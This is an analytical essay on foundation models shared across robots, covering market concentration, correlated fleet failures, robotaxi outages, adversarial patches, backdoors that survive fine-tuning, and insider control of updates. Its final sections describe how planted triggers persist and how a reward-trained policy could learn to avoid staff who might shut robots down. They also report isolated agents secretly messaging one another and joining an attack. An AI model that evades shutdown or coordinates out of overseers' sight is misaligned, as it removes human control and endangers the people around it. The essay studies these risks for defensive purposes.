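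Its co-founder Karol Hausman also stresses knowledge that robots don't have to collect. He worked at Google on RT-2, an early VLA, and in Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, he recalls a robot that moved a can to a picture of Taylor Swift although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. The model had learned who she was from the internet. This is a good argument for starting from a large pretrained model, but a weaker one against building one's own robot, because Genesis can also use such a model.

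Other companies emphasise how quickly a general model can adapt. Pete Florence, co-founder of Generalist, sees intelligence rather than hardware as the next frontier for robotics. Lonsdale, an investor who interviewed him, writes that the company's latest model can learn simple tasks in seconds. According to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, the British self-driving company Wayve has a model that can adapt to new vehicles and cities in weeks, and its partnerships with carmakers are a way to grow beyond robotaxis. Wayve can therefore spread its training costs over vehicles that other companies make and sell.

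These speed claims come from investors' websites, so they are weaker evidence than measured results. Still, measured results for arms with simple grippers are consistent with them, including Google DeepMind's tests with fewer than 200 examples. Gervet's case is stronger for hands with many joints, where even the latest general models fail more often.

Xiaomi's results give some support to both sides. Its model controls several kinds of robot, but its cheap data came from a device that closely resembles the robot's gripper. Genesis's glove is based on the same principle. I suspect this match between the recording device and the robot matters more than whether one company makes both. If so, Gervet is right about the data, but another company could follow his advice by publishing the design of a hand and letting others build it.

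The blogger kylegetsiv (2026) went to Actuate, a conference for robotics developers, to ask whether full-stack robots or hardware-independent models were more likely to succeed, and found good arguments on each side but no consensus.

### Why the market might concentrate

High fixed costs favour large sellers. If a shared model costs F to develop and each copy costs c to install and support, a company that sells N machines spends F/N + c per machine on the model. If F is $190 million, development costs $19,000 per machine for a company that sells 10,000 machines and $190 for one that sells a million. The larger company can charge less, sell more and reduce its cost per machine further.

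Data can strengthen this effect because, as Candelon and Asséo point out, each deployment can generate data to train the next model. A company with many machines in use therefore meets more rare situations and may improve faster, which attracts more customers. Asséo has commercial ties to the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, so their optimism about the field calls for some caution.

Xiaomi's experiment suggests that this advantage has limits. A rival with an eighth of the pretraining data would have reached 53% success, against 75% with all of it. But customers may pay mostly for the last few percentage points of reliability. A robot that fails a quarter of the time needs somebody standing next to it, so a company whose extra data gets it to 99% could win nearly all the business from a rival at 95%.

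Developer tools can also tie companies to one supplier. *Actuate 26*, a press release from the software company Foxglove, announces a search tool for robot recordings that uses Nvidia's Cosmos models. An engineer could type "gripper drops a cup" and find the matching clips. Once a team has built its data selection and tests around such a tool, it has to re-index its recordings and check that the new results are as good if it switches to another model. This is a modest amount of work for one tool, but Nvidia also supplies the chips, simulators and starting models that many of the same developers use.

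Investors are spending as if a few companies will win a great deal. Venture investment in humanoid start-ups reached nearly $12 billion by the end of November 2026, more than twice the record set in all of 2025, according to figures from the data company Dealroom cited by Lichtenberg. FrenchWeb's *Embodied AI* reports that Wayve has raised €1.2 billion, and Globes reports that General Intuition is completing a round at a valuation of more than $6 billion.

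For now, this funding makes concentration less likely. At the example's $100 million each, $12 billion would pay for 120 separate models. Companies are unlikely to share a model just to save money while investors will finance duplicates, though that could change quickly if investors pull back.

### What could keep several suppliers in business

Open models let a newcomer skip much of the fixed cost. Xiaomi has promised to release the code and checkpoints of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, and Physical Intelligence has published π0.5 in a form that Xiaomi could fine-tune for its comparison. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, runs LeRobot, a project that collects models, data and robot designs, according to Sequoia Capital. A newcomer still has to pay for fine-tuning, its own data and testing. In the example, a free starting model would cut a specialist's costs to perhaps $15 million, so a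 small company could survive on one kind of machine.

Outside developers can also reduce the hardware cost. According to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*, Multiverse Computing says it shrank π0.5 by 60%. The smaller versions run on an 8-gigabyte robot computer where the original ran out of memory, and the company says they score higher on three public benchmarks. If independent tests confirm this, open models will compete on price as well as access.

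Machine makers also have bargaining power because they control the recordings. Lichtenberg reports that Dexory, a British company whose robots scan warehouse shelves up to 60 feet high, sells the data as well as the robots. A model developer that wants years of records from real warehouses has to buy them from Dexory or build its own fleet. Foxglove's tool can search recordings that stay in the customer's own storage, so a company can use outside software without handing over its archive.

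For many jobs, a cheap specialized model is good enough. Candelon and Asséo expect robots to spread task by task, and estimate that robots already do cleaning and inspection at scale, while general help at home is 10 to 15 years away. A floor-cleaning robot gains little from a model that can also fold shirts. Specialized models can also be very small. Figure says a network of 10 million parameters handles its humanoid's balance and replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code. A network that size could run on inexpensive hardware beneath a larger model from any developer.

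Finally, large customers may pay more to avoid depending on a supplier. Figure used to work with OpenAI but ended the partnership in 2025 to develop its robot AI itself. The Rundown Robotics reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company "will definitely" build a humanoid, which would make it a competitor of Figure. A robot maker that had entrusted its data and its model to OpenAI would then depend on a competitor.

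It seems most likely that a few starting models will be widely used, several of them open, and that many companies will fine-tune their own copies. Pretraining has the highest fixed costs and benefits most from pooled data, while testing and customer relationships are tied to the particular machine. The market would become more concentrated if adapting a model became so cheap that machine makers stopped keeping engineers who could do it, because they could not then easily switch suppliers.

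## How one fault can affect many machines at once

If many companies fine-tune copies of the same few models, a mistake in one model can reach machines from every company that uses it. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several machines fail together. A company that installs a single checkpoint in everything it makes is the most exposed.

### Following a fault from the data to the machines

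Take the van, the humanoid and the drone again, with a person about to cross their path. Suppose the software that prepared the training videos treated the frames of one large collection as twice as far apart in time as they really were. People in those videos then seem to walk at half their true speed, and the shared model learns to expect the same of the person ahead:

true position at time t = (12, 2 − t)

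predicted position at time t = (12, 2 − 0.5t)

The person is in the path from t = 1 to t = 3 seconds, but the model predicts t = 2 to t = 6. The van arrives after 1.5 seconds, when the model predicts a clear path, so it doesn't brake and hits the person. The drone would arrive after 2.4 seconds, when the model predicts that someone is in the way, so it stops. The humanoid arrives after 12 seconds, when the path is clear both in the prediction and in reality, so it walks on safely.

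All three machines receive the same wrong prediction, but only one has an accident. If the person starts nine metres ahead instead of twelve, the drone arrives after 1.8 seconds and hits them too. A team that tested the new checkpoint only on the drone at twelve metres would have approved it.

Faults in other parts of the system reach different groups of machines:

| Where the fault is | Example | Machines it can reach |
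|---|---|---|
| Shared model | It predicts that people walk too slowly | Every machine with that checkpoint, plus fine-tuned copies in which the flaw survives |
| One action head | The van's steering output has the wrong sign | Every van with that version of the head |
| Low-level controller | New firmware makes the humanoid's joints too soft | Every machine with that firmware, whichever model it runs |
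| Shared remote service | A server stops answering | Every machine that needs the server at that moment |

These boundaries hold only during operation. During training, an error in the van's recordings can reach the drone through the shared model unless developers freeze that model's weights. An intruder could also use any of these routes to cause faults deliberately.

### The same average, with worse bad days

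Sharing a model can leave the average number of failures unchanged and still make the worst days much worse. Suppose a company runs N machines, and each fails on a given day with probability p. Let Xᵢ be 1 if machine i fails that day and 0 if it doesn't. The average number of failures is Np, whether or not the machines tend to fail together. The variance, which measures how widely the daily number spreads around that average, also depends on every pair of machines:

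variance = Σᵢ Var(Xᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

Each of the N terms in the first sum equals p(1 − p). Each of the N(N − 1) terms in the second equals rp(1 − p), where r is the correlation between the failures of two machines. Adding them up gives:

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The standard deviation is the square root of this. With 10,000 machines and p = 0.0001, the average is one failure a day in every row of this table:

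| Correlation r | Standard deviation | Other failures to expect on a day when one machine fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 101 |
| 0.1 | 31.6 | 1,001 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between failures matters a great deal when failures are rare. Once one machine has failed, the probability that a given other machine fails on the same day is p + r(1 − p), where p is the usual daily probability of failure and r is the correlation. If p is 0.01%, this is about 1%, a hundred times the usual probability.

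For example, the fleet might average half a failure a day on 399 days out of 400, and have about 200 failures on the remaining day. That gives the same average of one a day, with a standard deviation of about 10. The company would have roughly a 40% chance of going a year without a bad day. If it did, it might size its recovery crews for one breakdown at a time.

The standard deviation doesn't measure how bad the worst day is. If all 10,000 machines in a fleet fail together on one day in a million, and fail independently at almost the usual rate on other days, the number of failures per day has nearly the same average and standard deviation as in the fleet with 200 failures on its bad days.

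The formula assumes that every machine has the same p and every pair the same r. But two vans on the same street share weather and traffic, so their failures are probably more closely correlated than those of a van and a humanoid in a warehouse. The formula also counts a stalled car and a fatal crash as one failure each. The value 0.01 is an illustration, not a measurement from a real fleet.

Replacing the single r with two correlations shows what a second kind of machine adds. Suppose half the fleet are vans and half are humanoids, with correlation r between machines of the same kind and s between a van and a humanoid:

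variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N/2 − 1)r + (N/2)s]

With r = 0.01 and unrelated models (s = 0), the standard deviation is 7.1. It rises to 10.0 if a shared model also raises s to 0.01. So most of the spread is already present when 5,000 vans run one checkpoint, and extending that checkpoint to humanoids increases it moderately.

A shared model may also have a lower p, because it learns from more data. If it halved p, the fleet would have half as many failures on average, but with r = 0.01 the standard deviation of the number of failures would still be about seven times that of independent machines with the original p.

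### Errors that separately built systems share

Separate models wouldn't fail independently either, so r = 0 is too optimistic an assumption for them. The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the programs vote on the output. The method relies on different programs failing on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

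Six of the versions never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if the versions had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. For instance, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people get them wrong in the same way.

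The published counts also show that diversity helped. Two versions picked at random failed together on about 13 tests in a million. That is 36 times as often as expected if their failures were independent, but still far below the average of about 700 failures in a million tests for a single version. By analogy, building a separate model for each machine would probably reduce the correlation between their failures without removing it.

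The experiment covered one problem. The programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misstated what they did. The researchers concluded that calculations of the method's reliability must allow for shared errors, but they did not claim that the method never works.

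A company can't easily prove that two reliable systems fail independently, as Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Suppose two models each fail on one day in 10,000. If their failures were independent, a machine running both would have both fail on the same day about once in 100 million days. A company testing both models on 10,000 machines would wait about 27 years, on average, to see one double failure.

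AI researchers call a similar problem algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each user, yet its correlated failures can leave everyone worse off than noisier but independent judgements would. Similarly, a van maker and a drone maker could each sensibly buy the best model available, but the city where both operate could then suffer worse disruptions because vans and drones could fail together.

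Two vans with identical checkpoints see different streets, so a shared flaw may cause an accident for one and never affect the other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the errors of institutions that use the same model as perfectly correlated, which is too strong a claim for robots.

Buying models from different suppliers offers less protection than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from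 the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although there is no publicly stated connection between them.

For copies of one model, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68. The variance formula gives the number of independent forecasters that ten such copies are worth:

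N / [1 + (N − 1)r] = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

All ten copies answered the same questions. They therefore resemble ten vans at one junction more than ten vans in ten cities.

Estimates of how much of this agreement comes from sharing a model depend on the comparison. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) points out that any measurement of excess agreement needs a baseline for how often independent models would agree. For example, a heavy snowstorm would stop cars from several makers even if they shared no software. A fair test would compare machines that share a model with machines that don't, in the same storm.

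### Two robotaxi stalls

Robotaxi companies already run thousands of similar machines, and their failures show how a local problem can affect a whole fleet. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm this.

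*Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the San Francisco outage. But the outage led the cars to send so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the traffic jams. Waymo halted the service and resumed it a day later, according to *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

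An example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, there is almost no wait. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a worker. This happens even though no car has broken down and each request is reasonable. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, notes that some of Waymo's stalled cars blocked others, so handling each car as a separate problem may not be enough.

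In the second stall, on the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan, China, some in the middle lane of a busy elevated ring road. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026).

According to a more specific but unofficial account on the Chinese news site ifeng, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions and passengers stranded for nearly two hours. If this account is right, a rule meant to make one faulty car safe became a hazard when a hundred cars followed it at once. Baidu suspended the service across Wuhan the next day, and ifeng reports that it resumed in parts of the city about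 four months later.

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is correct, it may be of little use for predicting what happens during the next blackout.

### Software faults across a whole fleet

Waymo's recalls more closely resemble a fault in a shared model. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, traces one fault to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do.

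An older feature makes the cars keep out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. The feature had not caused this before the update.

Even if a new version of a shared world model made better predictions on average, those predictions might trigger a hidden flaw in the van's planner, a different one in the humanoid's action head and none in the drone's.

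All 3,067 cars had the fault, but Waymo knew of only 12 related traffic citations over seven weeks, and no collisions. The failures were scattered because a car failed only when it met a stopped school bus in certain circumstances. In San Francisco, by contrast, the power cut caused the same problem for many cars at once. For many machines to fail together, they usually need a shared trigger as well as a shared weakness, and the failure of a remote service can be both.

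Another recall involved a fault in more than one version of a driving system. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but still drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. Waymo gave no technical cause, so it is unclear whether the two generations share a trained model or only a rule about how to treat water.

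These events all involve cars, so they are only partial evidence about a model that runs several kinds of machines. They show that shared software and services can cause widespread failures among cars, but not how often a flaw that affects a car would also affect a humanoid or a drone.

Separate success rates for each body don't show that either. The navigation model S2E failed in 7% of simulated runs on a four-legged robot and 60% on a humanoid. If both robots attempted the same runs, the humanoid might have failed in every run where the four-legged robot did, or in none of them. The correlation between their failures could therefore be anywhere from −0.34 to 0.22. To measure it, developers would have to publish the result of each run for each body and repeat the test with separately trained models.

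### Learning from the whole fleet

Fleet learning connects the machines more closely. Each robot runs the current checkpoint of the shared model and records what it saw, what it did and how well it went. A central system trains the model on all the robots' recordings and sends the new version back to them.

AgiBot introduced two such systems in 2026. Scalable Online Post-Training, from January, keeps training VLAs while robots work in the real world. Learning While Deploying, from April, uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to improve one shared VLA from a whole fleet's experience.

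In a simplified version, one training step changes the shared parameters θ like this:

θ_new = θ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N

Here gᵢ is the gradient from robot i's recordings and η is the step size. If one robot in a fleet of 100 has a dirty camera, its recordings contribute 1% of the average, so they do little harm. An error in how the central system scores success is much worse. If the system counts any closed gripper as a successful grasp, every robot's recordings push the model towards closing the gripper without checking for the cup.

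If the error in each gradient has variance σ² and the errors have correlation r, the variance of the error in the average is:

(σ²/N)[1 + (N − 1)r]

As N grows, this approaches rσ² rather than zero. Adding robots therefore averages out their individual errors but not the error they share. The next round also starts from recordings that robots made with the flawed model, so the shared error can reinforce itself.

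### Whether a repair spreads as fast as a fault

People who favour shared models can reply that good updates spread the same way as bad ones. When one Waymo car drove into floodwater, the company restricted its whole fleet the same day, whereas other drivers learn nothing when a human driver survives a flooded road. The school-bus fix reached every affected car within 18 days of the decision to release it.

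For scattered failures, the reply is strong. Suppose engineers need to see k failures before they recognize a pattern, and then need T days to write, test and install a fix. If each of N machines fails at a rate of λ per day, the total number of failures before the repair is roughly:

failures = k + λNT

With k = 5, λ = 0.0001, N = 10,000 and T = 18, a shared fault causes 5 + 18 = 23 failures. If the fleet is instead split into ten groups of 1,000, each with its own model and a different fault that occurs equally often, each group has 5 + 1.8 = 6.8 failures. The total rises to 68 because engineers have to discover ten faults instead of one. The whole fleet also reaches its fifth failure after five days, while a group of 1,000 takes 50.

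An update comes too late when a shared trigger causes all the failures within an hour or two. Waymo's updates after the blackout may help its cars through the next one, but no update could have reached them in time that Saturday. The damage then depends on what the machines do before anyone can repair them.

A fix can also reach every machine without solving the problem. In June 2026, as part of a recall of 3,871 vehicles, Waymo began updating its software to keep its cars out of closed construction zones on freeways (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026). Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars had 11 more incidents in closed lanes, none involving collisions or injuries (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). A new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo has no final software fix yet, so it is keeping its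 cars off freeways for now.

T is likely to be longer with several kinds of machine because engineers have to test the repair on each. A fix for one kind may also not work for another. Waymo's new restriction on flooded roads would be useless to a drone, and a humanoid would need a different limit on water depth. If the company releases the fix for its vans first, its humanoids keep running with a flaw the engineers already know about.

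## Attacks, central control and unwanted goals

Attackers can exploit a flaw that engineers have found but not yet repaired everywhere. In the accidents described so far, many machines failed together only when something like a power cut triggered the same weakness in all of them, but an attacker can trigger such a weakness deliberately.

Deliberate harm could come from three sources, and each calls for different protection. An outsider could exploit a weakness that many machines share. Someone with authority over the shared model or its updates could misuse that authority. The model itself could pursue a goal that its operators did not intend.

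### Attacks that carry over between models

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that makes a model misinterpret a camera image. If one pattern worked on every robot, an attacker could disrupt machines from many companies without knowing which software they run. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated robot arms. They developed a pattern using OpenVLA, an open VLA trained on real robot recordings, then tried it on 12 other models. These were four versions of each of three architectures, with the four versions trained on different groups of tasks and each version run 500 times.

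| Architecture | Average failures without the pattern | Average failures with it | Range with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (used to develop the pattern) | 25.6% | 99.8% | 99.4–100% |
| UniVLA | 5.1% | 73.5% | 17.8–100% |
| CronusVLA | 8.3% | 17.8% | 11.4–26.2% |

The paper's headline figure is an average failure rate of 63.7%, but no model's rate was close to that. Seven models failed in more than 80% of runs and five in fewer than 30%.

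Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, found a similar divide. Their pattern, also developed with OpenVLA, cut success from 98% to 6% on another research group's model, which was built on OpenVLA and fine-tuned for four groups of tasks. On four models with the same base, each fine-tuned for one of those groups, average success fell from 97% to 44%. On π0, which has a different base and different training data, it fell only from 92% to 86%. Each figure comes from 400 simulated runs. The paper labels some results "physical", but the label describes the training data of the model used to develop the pattern, and those scores also come from a simulator. The trials on a real robot were qualitative.

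Changing the task gave less protection against attacks than changing the model. Lu and colleagues developed their pattern on a version of OpenVLA trained for long tasks, but on the jointly trained model it was about as effective for the other three groups of tasks as for the long ones. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) also reports that attacks developed on a base model carry over to its fine-tuned versions, though less well than between tasks.

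These results are worrying for a market in which many companies fine-tune the same few starting models. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) explains that developers usually freeze or only slightly change the part of a VLA that processes images. A van and a humanoid descended from one model could therefore process images in nearly the same way, even if their action heads are completely different.

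It is unknown whether an attack that works on the van would also work on the humanoid. A brief search found no attack that researchers had tested across different kinds of machine. Fu and colleagues' pattern exploits the way a VLA locates the robot's own arm in the image, so it probably wouldn't work on a van, whose forward camera shows no arm. A pattern that disturbs more general visual features might. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the body among the conditions that affect an attack's success, along with viewpoint, lighting and the layout of objects. Researchers could test this by showing the same pattern to several bodies that share a checkpoint, and to the same bodies running separately trained models.

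Protection can carry over too. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took changes that had made models more resistant on some tasks and applied them to models for other tasks, without further training against attacks. In physical trials with a PiPER robot arm and printed patterns, average success rose from 20.3% to 45.8%, though the arm still failed more than half the time.

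### Planted faults that survive fine-tuning

A model with a planted fault, or backdoor, works normally until a particular trigger appears, such as a certain object on a table. If a company downloads such a model and fine-tunes it on its own clean data, this mostly removes older kinds of backdoor.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, studied a kind that lasts. They tampered with three VLAs, fine-tuned them on clean data as a customer would, and scored what was left of the fault:

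score = (1 − S_trigger / C_trigger) × (S_normal / C_normal)

S is the tampered model's success rate and C is an untampered model's, each measured with and without the trigger in the scene. A high score means the tampered model fails when the trigger is present and otherwise works as well as the untampered one. In simulation, the average scores were 95.3% for OpenVLA, 91.7% for SpatialVLA and 85.9% for π0.5. Three older methods scored between 8% and 32% on OpenVLA.

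On a physical Franka arm the average score was 79.8%, which makes the effect sound larger than it was, because the arm usually failed even without the attack. The untampered model succeeded in only 29.3% of trials. The tampered model succeeded in 28.3% without the trigger and about 5% with it, so the fault clearly survived.

The faults persist after fine-tuning because it changes some parts of a model much more than others. Zhou and colleagues found that the vision and language parts changed 100 to 1,000 times less than parts such as the action head. In a design with one shared model and separate heads, the shared parts are the ones that barely change. A developer who freezes the shared model and trains only a new head, as in the HPT experiments, would leave any fault in the shared model untouched.

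*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tests a fault that is planted through 1% of the training data and set off by a trigger. In simulation, the trigger produced the planted behaviour in 86.4% of runs at first and in 73.4% after 5,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean data. Success on normal tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so the trigger probably worked less often partly because the robot got worse at tasks in general.

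The 1% figure matters for fleets that learn from their own recordings. A planted fault doesn't average out the way errors from one robot's dirty camera do, because the clean recordings contain few or no examples of the trigger. Training on them therefore does little to remove the model's response to it.

Attacks can also spread through world models. Liu and colleagues warn that a tampered video generator can produce many faulty training examples, which then affect policies that never trained on the original bad data. A company that uses one world model to create training scenes for its vans, humanoids and drones could pass a fault to all three, even if their policies share no parameters.

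### Ordinary security holes

An attacker may not need to fool the AI to take control of a robot. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme described two sets of flaws in the Unitree G1 EDU, a humanoid robot, that let an attacker take over the computer controlling its motors and camera. An attacker within Bluetooth range could exploit one of these sets. According to *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a report in the Russian security magazine Хакер, Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots and showed that one compromised robot could attack another, though he tested this with only two robots in the same room.

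Unitree's cloud service also did not check whether the person requesting a robot's key owned that robot. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* reports that Unitree has apparently fixed this, but that nobody had publicly confirmed a repaired version of the robot's own software when Laflamme published his findings.

*Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026) reports that an earlier audit of the G1 found fixed keys, which mean that a weakness in one unit can be exploited in others. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes Shark robot vacuums that could command each other. None of these weaknesses depends on a shared AI model, so giving each kind of machine its own model would not protect machines that share Bluetooth code or a cloud service.

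For now, flaws like these seem more serious than adversarial patches. A patch has to be in front of the camera and usually just makes the robot fail, while someone who controls the robot's computer can choose what it does.

### Who controls the weights, keys and updates

People inside the company, or those who can give it orders, don't need to find a weakness in the system. What they can do depends on which parts they control.

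Someone who can change the weights (the shared model's parameters) can add a hidden behaviour to the next version. Zhou and colleagues assume this access. But Gao and colleagues point out that releasing new weights does not by itself activate them on a robot, so changing them doesn't put the new version on any machine. An attacker who can only copy the weights, as anyone can with an open model, can still develop a pattern on the same model that the robots run.

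A signing key is a secret number that a developer uses to mark a file as genuine. Each machine checks the mark before it installs the file. A valid mark proves that someone with the key approved the file and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't prove that the file is safe. A thief with the key and a way to deliver files could therefore make machines accept a harmful update. If vans, humanoids and drones all accept the same key, one theft exposes all of them. A company can avoid this by using a separate key for each kind of machine, even when the checkpoint is identical.

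Someone who controls only the update service can't alter a signed file without detection. They can still withhold a repair and, if the machines accept older versions, send out one with a known flaw.

Remote commands take effect fastest because they don't require a new model. Waymo used this power to restrict its whole fleet on the day of a flood, but a dishonest operator could use it to strand the fleet. Removing the power would also remove the quickest way to stop a fleet that has become dangerous.

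| Degree of sharing | What one person at the model's developer could affect | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tools | Models that teams later train with the altered tools | Each team tests and releases its own model |
| Shared starting point | Every copy that makers fine-tune from the altered model, if the change survives | Each maker holds its own keys and decides when to update |
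| Shared checkpoint | Every machine that installs the update | Signing, tests on each body and gradual release |
| Shared running model | Every connected machine, immediately | Limits that each machine's own computer enforces |

Sharing a model reduces the number of people who could do harm but increases the harm each could do. If five people can release updates for each model, then 15 people could each misuse one kind of machine when three kinds have separate models, whereas five people could each misuse all three kinds when they share a checkpoint. As with accidental faults, the average harm may stay the same while the worst case becomes more severe.

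Requiring two people to approve each release helps a great deal if they act independently. If each of the five has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being willing to misuse the fleet, the chance that at least one is willing is about 0.5%. The chance that at least two are willing is about 0.001%, which is 500 times lower. But this calculation no longer holds if a chief executive, a new owner or a government pressures all five at once.

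A manager who wants 10,000 delivery drivers to break the law needs thousands of them to agree, and some will refuse or tell a journalist, whereas whoever controls a fleet of robots can do it with only a valid update. This is probably the most important political difference between robots and human workers. An owner could also cause harm that doesn't look like an attack, for instance by having the machines record people in their homes or refuse service in one district.

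### Copies of a model and one model in command

A world model only predicts, so an unwanted goal has to come from the part that chooses actions, either a policy or the score that a planner tries to improve. For example, a company might train a delivery policy by trial and error, rewarding it for each parcel delivered. Robots that avoid staff who might switch them off would deliver more parcels, so training could strengthen this habit even though nobody asked for it.

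If 10,000 robots run copies of that policy, they may all avoid the staff. Their behaviour would be similar, but they wouldn't be coordinating. Each robot would be responding to its own surroundings, and none would need to know that the others exist. Coordination requires more, and one running model that commands the whole fleet already has most of what it needs:

| What coordination needs | Many separate copies | One running model in command |
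|---|---|---|
| A common aim | Possible, because the parameters are identical | Already one system |
| Agreement on when to act | Messages between robots or a trigger they all receive | The existing command link |
| Knowledge of the other machines | Only if the robots share it | Data from every connected machine |
| Physical access | Whatever each robot happens to be near | Machines it can send where it wants |
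| Effect of cutting the network | The copies keep running | It loses every machine at once |

Robots could act together without communicating if they all responded to the same trigger, but the trigger would have to reach the model through its inputs. Many robot policies receive only camera images, an instruction and joint readings, so they can't act on a date unless someone puts it in the instruction. An instruction sent to the whole fleet is therefore a more plausible trigger than an event that each robot would have to detect separately.

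Copies of the model also need somewhere to store a plan. Most policies use only a short history, and their parameters don't change during operation. A robot that has no record of the last ten minutes can still repeat an unwanted behavior, but it can hardly carry out a week-long plan. This would change if developers gave the robots long-term memory or let them write notes to one another.

According to the evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages and took part in a joint attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. This is evidence about software agents, not robots, and there appears to be no published test of whether copies of a robot model would coordinate similarly.

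The planning layer deserves more concern than the layer that moves the joints. A planner such as Google DeepMind's ER 2 works with language and can direct several robots. If it also had memory and access to other software, it would resemble the agents in the July incident, but it would control physical machines. Unwanted aims are therefore more likely to appear in the planner than in the action policy, and developers who test only the action policy could miss them.

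### The sceptical case

Sceptics can point out that today's robots fail too often to carry out a long physical plan reliably, whether the plan is the model's own or an insider's. In Zhou and colleagues' physical tests, the untampered arm covered an object with a towel in only 24% of trials. NavFoM's simulated drone reached 6% of its targets on unfamiliar maps.

Limited ability greatly reduces the risk from unwanted goals, but it protects much less against sabotage, because causing a failure takes no skill. The danger also depends on which machine fails. A van can be dangerous without hands because it carries so much kinetic energy. A three-tonne van moving at 8 metres per second has 96,000 joules, while a 60-kilogram humanoid walking at 1 metre per second has 30.

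Local controllers help against all three risks if they can reject harmful commands and the attacker can't reach them. A controller that only keeps the robot balanced will still carry out a harmful command. In the Unitree case, the attacker gained control of the computer that ran the motors, so a limit enforced only by software on that computer would have done little to stop the attack.

Poor connectivity makes it harder to misuse remote commands or run a whole fleet from one model. But it does not remove a fault already in each machine's checkpoint, and it delays the repair.

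Differences between bodies make it hard for an attacker to control many kinds of machine precisely. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) explains that many VLAs output only a gripper position, and a separate model of each robot then calculates the joint angles. The paper considers the difficulties of transfer between bodies "evaded rather than solved". A hidden behaviour learned on one arm might therefore produce only a clumsy movement on another.

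This protection is likely to weaken. In the shirt-bagging test by Ai and colleagues, π0.7 changed its approach to suit the new robot. The small robot had to hold the bag open with one arm and insert the shirt with the other, while the taller single arm could lift the shirt and drop it in. A model that can adapt a useful skill to a new body could probably adapt a harmful one too.

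## Safeguards that work independently of the shared model

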